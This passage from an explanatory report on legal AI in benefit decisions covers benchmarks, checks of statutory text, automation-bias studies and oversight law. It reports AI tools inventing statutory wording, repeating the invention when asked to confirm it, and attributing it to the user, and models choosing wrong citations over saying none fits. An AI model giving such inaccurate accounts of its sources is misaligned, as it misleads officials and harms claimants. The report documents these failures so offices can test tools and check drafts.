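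The test was also easier than real research in one way: the questions named the jurisdiction or kind of law to search. Even so, scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions. The selection of products may also have made the industry look better than it is, since vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) notes that an earlier Vals report on other legal tasks covered products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow. None of those companies is in the legal research results.

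The large vendors' tools did much worse in a test on unemployment law. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US states' unemployment insurance statutes. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50 percent. Westlaw's tool often reported laws that did not exist, while Lexis+ AI missed 71 percent of those that did. Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query may have contributed to its errors, because the team had to cut most of the explanation accompanying each question.

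A research tool called STARA, which some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83 percent. It searches whole state codes and adds definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each piece of text before a model reads it.

The answer key came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile. The team checked the 181 laws that STARA had apparently invented and found that 135 were real provisions missing from the survey. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92 percent. The largest group of omissions concerned waivers of overpayments. For California, the survey listed only financial hardship as a ground for waiver, but the statute also allows it for claimants who were not at fault if recovery would be unfair.

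STARA's corrected score is not comparable with the vendors' scores, because the team did not recheck all of the vendors' apparent errors. In a check of three topics, 5 of the 47 laws that Westlaw's tool appeared to have invented were real, as were 3 of the 8 from Lexis+ AI. A full correction would therefore probably have improved Westlaw's score much less than it improved STARA's.

How a question is asked can change the answer too. Lexis+ AI changed half its answers on 24 questions when the team asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent. Many of STARA's remaining errors involved expired rules that were still printed in the code, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. The questions were unclear about whether such rules should count, which is why a test question needs a date.

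### Right answers without the right law

A tool can reach the right answer without finding the law that supports it. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) collected 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law and about 1.8 million statute passages. Even with each search limited to the correct state or territory, a keyword search found at least one relevant statute in its first ten results for only 41 percent of the questions. One method that searched by meaning did so for 51 percent.

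GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was right about 48 percent of the time with no legal text, which is no better than guessing. It reached 71.7 percent with retrieved statutes, but also 68.5 percent when Zheng and colleagues replaced the statutes with another model's speculation about which legal rules might apply. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without any statutes. A test that marks only the final "yes" or "no" would give a tool credit for answers that an officer couldn't defend, so markers have to check the sources as well.

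Models also tend to choose a source when the correct one is missing, as they did with statutes in the Korean fire-safety test. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with US case law. Each item was a passage from a court opinion that cited an earlier case but had the description of that case's decision removed. The models had to pick the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these".

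When no description was correct, six text-generating models still picked one, at rates from 38 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86 percent for the worst model. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 81 percent of the time. Most of the models were small and cheap, and all ran with little or no reasoning, so an office might get better results from a stronger model. Demir also tested decision models, which give each option a probability instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong description 30 percent of the time, but it also answered "none" for 26 percent of the items that had a correct description.

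When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, but unnecessary human reviews rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir multiplies the rate of wrong citations by this ratio, *k*, and adds the rate of unnecessary reviews, so a lower score is better. If the two errors are equally bad (*k* = 1), Gemini alone scores 21.4 and the pair 22.1, so the pair is slightly worse. If a wrong citation is five times as bad (*k* = 5), Gemini alone scores 95.0 and the pair 59.7, so the pair is clearly better.

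### A test to run before adoption

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation covers particular tools on particular tasks. An office can make up for much of this by testing a tool with a few hundred questions of its own. The table shows a possible set of 200, with examples from the invented overpayment case.

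| Questions | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 closed cases | Must this claimant repay the overpayment from May 2022? | The right result, with the provisions that support it |
| 40 on amended provisions | How long does the authority have to recover an overpayment made on 31 March 2026? What if it was made on 1 April? | Six years for the March payment and three for the April one |
| 40 with false premises | Official error always cancels the debt, so how do I close this case? | A correction: the claimant must also have been unable to know about the overpayment |
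| 40 with no answer in the store | Does this mistake count as official error? | A statement that the definition is missing |

**Choosing the questions.** The office should draw the closed cases at random, because staff who choose them will tend to pick the unusual ones they remember. It should remove personal details and not show the vendor the questions before the test. For the last group, someone can delete a provision from a test copy of the store. The tool should also answer the same questions with the provision restored, since otherwise a tool that refused everything would get full marks. Similarly, the false-premise group needs some companion questions whose premises are true. If the vendor won't supply an editable copy of the store, the office can ask about a law it knows the store does not cover.

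The original decision in a closed case may have been wrong, even if nobody appealed. To write the answer key, two lawyers should therefore work out each answer independently and record the result, the provisions and the version of them that applied. When an answer from the tool or from staff conflicts with the key, the lawyers should recheck the law and correct the key if necessary. They need to do this for both the tool's and the staff's answers, or the corrections will favour whichever they checked.

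To test a tool, the office should randomly assign officers to two groups that answer the same questions, one with their usual resources and the other with the tool. It should record how long the officers take, including time spent checking the tool's sources. It should also record the answers the tool gives without an officer, because a tool can do well alone and still make officers' work worse, for example if they stop looking up the law themselves. Asking the tool each question three times will show how much its answers vary.

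The people marking the answers should not know whether each one came from an officer or the tool. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each important legal claim by whether the cited authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date. In the overpayment case, this would catch an answer that accurately quotes the new three-year limit, which does not apply. Markers should also record an error as serious if an officer relying on it would change the outcome or deprive the claimant of a right.

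**Deciding what counts as a pass.** The office should write its rule before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent months on a project will be tempted to excuse a near miss. A reasonable rule might have three parts:

- Officers with the tool make no more serious errors on the closed cases than officers without it.
- The tool stays below a fixed error limit in each of the other three groups.
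- The combined cost of wrong answers and needless refusals stays below a set figure, with the cost ratio agreed in advance.

The separate limits matter because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. A tool that got half of the questions on amended provisions wrong and all the others right would score 90 percent overall. It could still get a large share of live cases wrong in an office where the law had just changed.

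A test of two hundred questions can expose a bad tool, but it is too small to prove that a tool is safe. If the tool makes no serious errors in 80 closed cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 cases with no serious errors. The comparison with staff is also uncertain at this size, since a difference between six serious errors and four could easily be due to chance. Small authorities that apply the same law could pool their cases to get more reliable results.

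A tool that fails the test may still be useful for a narrower job. For instance, if the software allows it, an office could let staff use the tool to find current provisions but not to answer questions about past periods. A pass applies only to the version tested, so the contract should require the vendor to announce changes to the model, the search or the store. The office can then repeat the test before staff use the new version on real claims.

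## Checking the retrieved text before relying on it

Even a tool that passes an office's test will get some cases wrong, so an officer has to check the law in each draft before relying on it. The check consists of seven questions:

1. Does the provision exist?
2. Does the quoted wording match the official source exactly?
3. Is this the applicable version?
4. Does it cover this place and this person?
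5. What do the definitions, exceptions and cross-references add?
6. Has a court or a higher-ranking rule changed its effect?
7. Does it support what the draft says?

The list starts with the first two questions because they are quick to answer and expose invented law before the officer spends time interpreting it. The seventh question comes last because the officer must read the right version of a provision and its conditions before judging what it supports.

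### Existence and exact wording

A citation can pass the first check but fail the second, as one did in the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026). An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the court to transfer his cases to a replacement. The draft order also released him from liability for his work as a liquidator. The judge knew of no express power to grant that release and asked Pinsent Masons for its source. The law firm replied with a quotation from rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, which apparently let the court provide for "the release of the outgoing officeholder".

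Rule 12.37(5) exists, but it only limits who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator. An AI program that the firm was piloting had invented the quoted words. The judge discovered that the words were invented by looking up the rule on legislation.gov.uk, the UK's official legislation website, and in a practitioners' textbook. The judge then read the neighbouring rules, in case the letter had the wrong number, and searched the whole set of rules for phrases from the quotation. An officer can use the same method to tell a misnumbered provision from an invented one.

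Asking the tool to confirm its own quotation is a poor substitute for checking the official text. A junior solicitor at the firm twice asked the tool for the exact words of the rule, and both times it produced the invented text, with a warning to verify it on the official site. When the solicitor asked for the source, it attributed the words to the solicitor's earlier message. After the judge objected, it first placed them in rule 12.37(8), which was also wrong. It reported that the wording was not in the rule only after the solicitor pasted in the full official text.

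More reviewers did not help either, because none of them opened the rule. The partner assumed the quotation was accurate, and a senior associate only skimmed the letter because the partner had already approved it. The program gave its last warning at 2.42pm, including advice that checking would take a few minutes. The solicitor sent the letter at 2.51pm. The judge pointed out that such applications have no opposing party to catch a mistake. Many benefit decisions also lack this safeguard, since a claimant without an adviser may not know that a quotation is wrong.

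### Official and unofficial texts

The High Court quoted an earlier judgment, *Ayinde* (2025), which requires lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources. These include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The list is just as useful to a benefits officer, although the duty applies to lawyers.

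Even a government website may publish text that has no legal force. Most officers will read a consolidated text, which combines a law with its later amendments. The UK site, legislation.gov.uk, calls this a "revised" version, because in UK law consolidation means passing a new act to replace older ones. The table compares that site with EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations in the United States. It draws on legislation.gov.uk's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* and the other two sites' descriptions of themselves.

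| Site | Legal status, by its own account | What the date on the page means | Where to confirm the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| legislation.gov.uk | Official place of publication for new legislation; revised versions may lag behind | The start of each version | The list of outstanding changes and the amending law |
| EUR-Lex, consolidated texts | No legal effect; for documentation only | When the latest amendment included began to apply | The Official Journal |
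| eCFR | An editorial compilation, not an official legal edition | When the editors last updated it and, separately, when the text last changed | The official code, the daily Federal Register and the List of CFR Sections Affected |

The UK site keeps all acts up to date, along with regulations made since 2014. It updates only some older regulations, including many that concern the Department for Work and Pensions, so an officer who opens one of the others may find only the original wording. The *Social Security Administration Act 1992* carries a notice that revised legislation "may not be fully up to date". A change in the law can apply before the site shows it. According to *United Kingdom*, from the Publications Office of the EU, UK courts recognise legislation whether or not anyone has published it.

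The delay can be long enough to affect a case. The site aims to add amendments to the text within three months of their taking effect, and its list of outstanding changes typically takes four to eight weeks to include new legislation. An amendment may therefore be missing from both the text and the warning above it for a time. If the rules in the invented overpayment case were British, an officer in May 2026 might find the old six-year limit with no sign that it had changed on 1 April. Six years is the right limit for the overpayment from 2022, but an officer who relied on the same page for an overpayment from April 2026 would apply the wrong one. New legislation normally appears on the site within 24 hours of its printed publication, so the officer should search there for recent amending regulations.

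A text on EUR-Lex with an old date at the top may still be current, since it may not have been amended since then. The site has no consolidated version of an act that has never been amended or corrected, so an officer who searches only the consolidated texts could mistake a genuine act for an invented one. The authentic text is in the Official Journal. Since 1 July 2013, only the Journal's electronic edition has been authentic, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Legal notice*. The *Legal notice* also introduces a tool for checking the edition's electronic signatures.

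The eCFR is much quicker and is generally current within two business days, according to its *Recent Changes* (2026). It links to rules that are not yet in force and inserts them on the day they take effect. For example, an amendment that the Federal Register published on 8 December 2025 did not enter the eCFR's text until late February 2026. An officer deciding a case about a future period therefore has to follow those links as well as read the text. The eCFR's *Title 1* (2026) was up to date as of 9 July 2026 and last amended on 29 December 2022. Only the first date shows how current the page is.

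### The applicable version

*Commencement* is the date a provision comes into force, and it can differ between groups of people. Section 71ZB of the UK's *Social Security Administration Act 1992* lets the government recover overpayments of universal credit and some other benefits. According to an official note to the Act, the section took effect in stages on 1 July 2012, 1 October 2012 and 29 April 2013. For jobseeker's allowance and employment and support allowance, the last stage covered only "new style" awards. Two people who received benefits with the same name on the same day could therefore come under different recovery rules.

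The timeline on legislation.gov.uk gives a start date for each version, which the site defines as the earliest date on which the version had effect "to any extent or for any purpose". A version may have started for some purposes well before it applied to a particular claimant, so the officer also needs to read the commencement notes, then open the amending law and look for a transitional clause.

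An officer who opens a past version should also look at the current page, because the site does not list outstanding changes beside past versions. Some regulations made before 2018 and since revoked in full may have no past versions on the site, so the officer would need to find them through a legal publisher or a library.

The draft should then state which version it quotes. In the Upper Tribunal's *PS v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (SPC)* (2016), the judge introduced section 71, an older recovery rule, with the words "at the date of decision". With a date like this, a reviewer doesn't have to guess which version the officer read and can check whether the date was the right one to use.

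### Place, person and connected provisions

Near-identical laws can apply in neighbouring places. Section 69ZB of the *Social Security Administration (Northern Ireland) Act 1992* provides for recovering overpayments of universal credit and other benefits in much the same words as section 71ZB. The visible difference is that it gives the power to "the Department" rather than the Secretary of State. A single provision can also have two current versions if an amendment changed it for Wales but not for the rest of the UK. The site's "show geographical extent" setting helps, but the extent shown may be wider than the area where the provision applies.

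The type of benefit can matter just as much. For housing benefit, a claimant does not have to repay an overpayment caused by official error if they could not reasonably have known about it. The Child Poverty Action Group's guide for advisers, *Dealing with UC overpayments* (2026), explains that other benefits have different rules. In *The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL* (2025), a claimant had properly declared his occupational pension when he claimed new-style employment and support allowance. The department failed to take it into account and paid him too much, yet the Upper Tribunal held that the overpayment was recoverable under section 71ZB. A tool that applied the housing benefit rule to this claimant would wrongly cancel the debt, even though the rule it quoted was real and current.

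The officer then reads the definitions, exceptions and cross-references in the versions that applied at the relevant time. A defined term used in its everyday sense, or a rule stated without conditions, suggests that the draft has missed one of these provisions. The officer can reasonably stop following cross-references when the next one could not change the result.

This reading is still needed even when the retrieved text matches the original word for word, because one law can change the effect of another without altering its text. On legislation.gov.uk, annotations called C-notes mark such changes with terms like "modified", "applied" or "excluded". A retrieval tool whose store contains only the text of each section would miss them.

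### Court rulings and higher-ranking rules

A court ruling can show that an authority lacks a power it has been using. Section 71 generally allows recovery of an overpayment if someone misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact. The DWP thought it could also recover other overpayments under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Wright's *Overpayments and recovery at common law* describes how the DWP's debt centre kept pursuing people even after the department had accepted that social security law did not allow recovery. The New Law Journal's *Social security* (2010) reports that the UK Supreme Court rejected the DWP's view in 2010, holding that section 71 was a comprehensive and exclusive scheme for overpayments made under benefit awards.

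An officer should search a database of judgments for the section number and for the phrase in dispute. If the provision is in a regulation, the officer should also check that it does not conflict with the act it was made under. A search that finds nothing is weak reassurance, because the relevant ruling may use different words. For a provision that an office applies every week, a lawyer should do this search once for everyone.

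### Whether the law supports the draft

*UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration decision of the UK's Upper Tribunal, reports a change to the tribunal's form for seeking judicial review. A legal representative must now confirm, in a signed statement of truth, that every authority cited exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the proposition of law for which the document cites it. The tribunal plans similar changes to its other forms.

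The two cases before the tribunal arose before the change, but they contained errors of each kind. In the first, an adviser cited *Horleston*, which does not exist, using the number of an equal pay case. When the judges asked Google's AI about *Horleston* in slightly different ways, it named several different panels of real judges as having decided it. In the second, the grounds cited *Dzineku-Liggison* to show that a policy on waiving fees was unlawful. That case is real, and one of the tribunal's judges recognised it as his own decision, but the number given was wrong and the judgment had not decided the point. Correcting the number would have satisfied the first two parts of the confirmation but not the third.

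An officer can check support for the draft's legal claim by writing it in one sentence and placing beside each part the exact words that justify it. Any part with nothing beside it is unsupported. The sentence needs to include the date and the place, which the tribunal's form does not mention. In the invented case, the new section supports the claim that "the authority has three years to recover an overpayment", which is true under current law. The transitional clause shows why it is false to say that "the authority had three years to recover this overpayment from May 2022".

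### What automatic checkers can catch

Software can do some of these checks. A program can look up a citation in an official database and compare the name there with the name in the draft, which would have exposed *Horleston*. Another can compare a quotation word for word with the official text. That would have caught the invented insolvency rule, although a checker that looked only for the number 12.37(5) would have passed it.

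Misapplied sources are harder to catch because a person or program has to read them and judge what they establish. A language model can attempt this, but in Demir's tests, models often picked a description of a case even when none of the options was right. The insolvency program did detect the mismatch once it had the full official rule, so a checker should probably work from the official text rather than the model's memory, although one success does not show how often this works.

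A citation checker can look up only the citations in the draft, so the draft in the overpayment case would pass every lookup despite omitting the transitional clause. A checker that uses the same store as the tool may also confirm an outdated version because the store lacks the current one.

An office can test a checker by planting known errors in old drafts. It should count separately how many invented, misquoted, outdated and misapplied provisions the checker finds. After a lookup, "Citation found" is a more accurate label than "verified", which may lead officers to skip the remaining checks.

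### A time budget for the overpayment case

Suppose the tool's draft claims that the debt in the invented case is out of time because the authority had only three years, and that official error exempts the debt in any event. The times in minutes below are also invented, and an office should replace them with the times it recorded when it tested the tool.

| Check | What the officer finds | Minutes |
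|---|---|---|
| Existence | Both sections are in the official source | 2 |
| Wording | Both quotations are exact | 3 |
| Version | The amending regulations contain a transitional clause that keeps six years for this debt | 10 |
| Place and person | The rules cover this region and this benefit | 3 |
| Definitions, exceptions and cross-references | The exemption also depends on what the claimant could have known, and "official error" has its own definition | 8 |
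| Courts and higher rules | No ruling or statute changes either section | 10 |
| Support | The first claim is wrong, and the second is unproven until the officer has examined the facts | 4 |
| **Total** | | **40** |

Suppose also that an officer without the tool needs 60 minutes to research the law and write the draft, including reading the official text. With the tool, producing a draft takes 5 minutes and checking it takes 40, so the tool saves 15 minutes if the draft is sound. This draft is not sound, and if correcting it takes another 20 minutes, the total is 65 minutes, 5 more than without the tool.

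If a share *p* of drafts needs correcting, the average time with the tool is 45 + 20*p* minutes. When one draft in four needs correction, the average is 50 minutes, 10 fewer than without the tool. The saving disappears when three in four need correction. Even if the draft needs no correction, an experienced officer who can settle a familiar question in 40 minutes will lose time if checking the draft takes as long as it does in harder cases.

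Automating the first two checks would save only 5 of the 40 minutes. Most of the time is spent checking versions, connected provisions and court rulings, and many cases need the same checks. A lawyer could check the time limit once and record its versions, transitional clause, definitions and relevant rulings for all officers to use. Each officer would then only match the record to the dates, benefit and facts of the case, which might take 12 minutes. Producing the draft takes another 5 minutes, so a sound draft would take 17 minutes.

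Officers without the tool could then use the same record, so 60 minutes would no longer be the right comparison. If the record cut their time to 30 minutes, it would save 30 minutes and the tool would save a further 13. An office short of money might therefore do better to pay for the record first. A second lawyer should check the record, and recheck it after each amendment, because a mistake in it would affect every case that relied on it.

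## Reaching a decision without deferring to the tool

An officer can check every provision in a draft and still not decide the case independently. Suppose the officer in the invented overpayment case has corrected the time limit, and the draft now sets out the exemption for official error accurately. It concludes that the claimant should have noticed the overpayment, because the authority sent a letter in May 2022 that listed the wrong income. But a note in the file records that the claimant had moved a month earlier and the letter went to the old address. An officer who has read the note but signs the draft anyway because it looks thorough is showing *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong.

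The draft states the law correctly, so checking it against the legal text would not reveal this mistake. The officer still has to weigh the evidence and, if the money is recoverable, decide whether to waive the debt. A finished draft can influence both steps, because it includes some facts from the file and omits others.

### Experiments with predictions and scores

Much of the evidence on how officials and judges treat machine advice comes from experiments that use predictions or scores rather than legal text. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three such experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In all three experiments, participants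 followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, which suggests that they did not defer to machines in particular.

The second experiment, with 904 members of the public, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction from an algorithm or an expert more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, had made the civil servants more alert.

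In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) cite this work as demonstrating automation bias in public administration, although it found no evidence of the bias. However, its design could detect only whether people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. People who trusted both equally, and too much, would have produced the same result. The finding is therefore more reassuring for an office where AI drafts replace a colleague's drafts than for one where officers previously worked without a draft.

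Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest on what terms someone can go home before trial. The score estimates how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again. The judge saw it in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Across about 1,900 first arrests, seeing the score made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail. These results are hard to reconcile with a judge who simply followed the tool, unless the judge already agreed with most of its recommendations. But they do not show how the judge treated bad advice, because nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have returned to court.

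### Trials with language models

These findings may not apply to language models, which supply reasons and citations as well as a conclusion. The largest trial with legal text took place in Pakistan, where *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested a retrieval tool called JudgeGPT on 1,559 trial judges. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a collection of 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. It cited retrieved passages in footnotes that judges could open.

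The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lectures on using it, with practice in checking its sources. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took the general course without the tool. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course.

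Court records were available only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by how many of their judges were in the targeted group. A district with the median level of exposure resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written opinions rose slightly.

Neither quality measure shows whether judges rejected wrong advice. A losing party may lack the money to appeal, or may not notice that a precedent does not support the ruling. The researchers also compared opinions that the judges themselves had submitted, using a GPT model to choose the better one in each pair. The pooled assessments of two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 70.6 percent of the time, close to the 73.0 percent agreement between the lawyers. That supports using the model to grade legal writing, but a judge can still adopt a mistaken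 draft in a well-written opinion.

The chat logs are more direct evidence of how to limit deference. Targeted training moved judges towards asking for summaries and improvements to their own text, and away from open-ended legal questions. A judge can check reworded text against the original in a minute, but verifying an answer about unfamiliar law takes much longer. The training therefore seems to have reduced how often judges needed to resist the tool, which may be easier than teaching them to resist it.

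A smaller trial tested whether early help from AI weakens later reasoning. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes the trial, which Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz ran with about 100 upper-level law students. Students who used AI to combine legal sources did that task 50 to 70 percent better than the others, and faster. When everyone then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, those who had used it earlier still did better.

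The researchers suggest that AI had given these students a stronger foundation for their analysis. If so, a mistake in that foundation, such as a summary that leaves out a transitional clause, would probably carry over into the analysis too.

| Experiment | Who decided | What the machine supplied | Legal text? | What the experiment can establish about deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Members of the public and civil servants | A prediction about a teacher | No | Whether people follow an algorithm more than an expert |
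| Imai and colleagues | A judge deciding on release | A risk score | No | Whether seeing the score changes decisions |
| Mehmood and colleagues | Trial judges | Answers and drafts with cited sources | Yes | What judges ask for, but not whether they catch errors |
| Minnesota Law | Law students | Combined legal sources and revised memos | Yes | Whether early help affects later work without AI |

### How many errors a reviewer removes

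A reviewer can correct a tool's errors but can also introduce new ones. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 proposals and 1,000 of them are wrong. Reviewers who correct 60 percent of the wrong ones leave 400. If they also make 2 percent of the 9,000 correct proposals wrong, they add 180 errors, for a total of 580. If they correct only 20 percent and add the same 180 errors, the total is 980, only 20 fewer than with no review.

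The table also shows the time spent on reviews, assuming 12 minutes for each. An officer in the invented case took that long to match the facts to a lawyer's record of the law.

| | No review | Catch 60%, spoil 2% | Catch 20%, spoil 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals that remain | 1,000 | 400 | 800 |
| Correct proposals spoiled | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| **Total errors** | **1,000** | **580** | **980** |
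| Hours of review | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours per error avoided | – | 4.8 | 100 |

If a share *e* of proposals is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones and wrongly change a share *s* of the correct ones, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*. Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. With the numbers above, reviewers must catch more than 18 percent of the wrong proposals.

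A better tool makes this harder. If only 200 of the 10,000 proposals are wrong, reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors miss 80. If they also spoil 2 percent of the 9,800 correct proposals, they add 196 errors. The total is 276, which is 76 more than without review. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the tool's own error rate falls below about 3.2 percent. In practice, reviewers might interfere less with a better tool, but they might also pay less attention because errors would be rare.

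The calculation treats every error as equally bad, although a wrong demand for repayment usually does more harm than a wrong exemption. It also requires that the question have a right answer, so it works better for time limits and findings of fact than for waivers.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Governments often require human review without measuring what errors reviewers catch. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress officials' freedom to depart from its advice, and others call for meaningful human input. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and the policies then make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable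 without fixing them.

People can do harm by overriding a tool as well as by deferring to it. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations of lenient treatment more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

An oversight rule legitimises a tool when having a person in charge is taken as an answer to objections to the tool itself. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the score's limits and did not let it determine the sentence. Judges' freedom to disregard the score thus helped justify using it, without any measurement of how often they would recognise a bad one. Green adds that such rules give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shift blame to front-line staff.

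*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People see decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human, but at least part of that gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority. Perceived fairness matters in its own right, but people who are reassured by a human reviewer are also easier to mislead about a poor tool.

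One can reply to Green that the evidence on human failure is mixed, as the Dutch experiments show, and that much of it concerns risk scores. An officer can check a cited provision against the official text but has nothing similar to look up for a risk score. However, this helps only officers who have time to check, and a fluent argument may persuade them where a bare number would not.

Human intervention may also have value beyond catching errors. *Better together* defends oversight as a means to fairness and notes that the EU's Court of Justice has treated meaningful human intervention as contributing to fair decisions. This is a good argument for letting the claimant explain the missing letter to an official, but it gives little support to having an official sign off without hearing from the claimant.

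Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and supply evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply remove people. He also wants the public to review and approve the plan before adoption. This would rightly put the burden of proof on agencies. But reviewing the plan would not reveal the note about the old address in one claimant's file, so agencies would still need officers who can reject an approved tool's drafts.

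### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes effective human oversight a design requirement for high-risk systems. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
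- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias named in the act, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule of EU law to name one. The act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't explicitly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the interpretation that a provider could meet this duty just by adding a warning to the manual. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they think a provider should find out whether its measures work.

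Article 14 places its duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But the causes of automation bias also include tiredness, workload, training and the social environment, and an employer has far more influence over most of these than a software company does. Article 26(2) requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this plausibly obliges deployers to address the causes they control. An authority that trained its officers about automation bias but then gave each of them 80 drafts a day could not easily defend itself by pointing to the training.

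Measures against over-reliance can go too far. If the interface keeps warning officers that the draft may be wrong, some may start rejecting good advice, and the resulting bad decisions will harm claimants or the authority. The act names only over-reliance, which Laux and Ruschemeier suggest may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors as long as power stays with people. That choice would be defensible for waivers, which are meant to depend on the official's judgement, but much harder to defend for a date calculation.

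A breach can lead to a substantial fine but would be difficult to prove. A single bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, because the officer might have made the same mistake without the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. They also argue that legal decisions have no correct answer independent of legal procedure, so only another procedure can show that a decision was wrong. This is a serious obstacle for contested judgements, but it matters less for the time limit in the invented case, because an office can have two lawyers settle the answer in advance and count how many officers accept a draft that contradicts it.

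### Judges as overseers

A court could try to satisfy the act by making the judges who use a tool responsible for overseeing it. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) examines this arrangement, in which judges review each output and decide whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. Banks considers judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, concludes that the task is too big for them alone, and proposes another way to involve them.

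Part of the difficulty is that one judge sees only a few of the cases a tool handles. Suppose a tool omits a relevant exception in 5 percent of appeals of a certain type, and each of 50 judges hears 20 such appeals a year. Each judge would meet the omission once a year on average and could easily take it for a one-off, while someone who reviewed all 1,000 appeals would find about 50 examples. A judge also can't usually change the tool's store, replace its model or suspend it for other courts.

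*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) proposes dedicated oversight bodies for judicial AI for similar reasons, since judges may lack full control over the systems. The proposal resembles Green's remedy and the extra reviewer at another level that Baum and Laux recommend. Such a body should be able to correct or withdraw the tool, but letting it tell a judge how to treat a proposal in a pending case would threaten the judge's independence. The judge must still be free to reject an output in the case at hand and should have an easy way to report it.

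### Three orders of work

When the AI is used first, the officer starts by reviewing its summary or draft. This saves the most effort and can help, as the early results in Minnesota suggest. But the draft can limit what the officer thinks to check. An officer who reads that the claimant "received the letter of May 2022" may find the letter and never ask whether it was sent to the right address.

The officer can instead read the key evidence and note a provisional answer before opening the tool's draft. Green discusses this approach as a possible way to reduce over-reliance. It also makes the tool's influence measurable. If officers often change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the draft, they are deferring too much, and if they change wrong answers to right ones, the tool is helping. The method takes longer, and some officers may defend their first answer simply because they wrote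 it down. Keeping the note to one or two sentences and leaving the officer free to abandon it should limit both problems.

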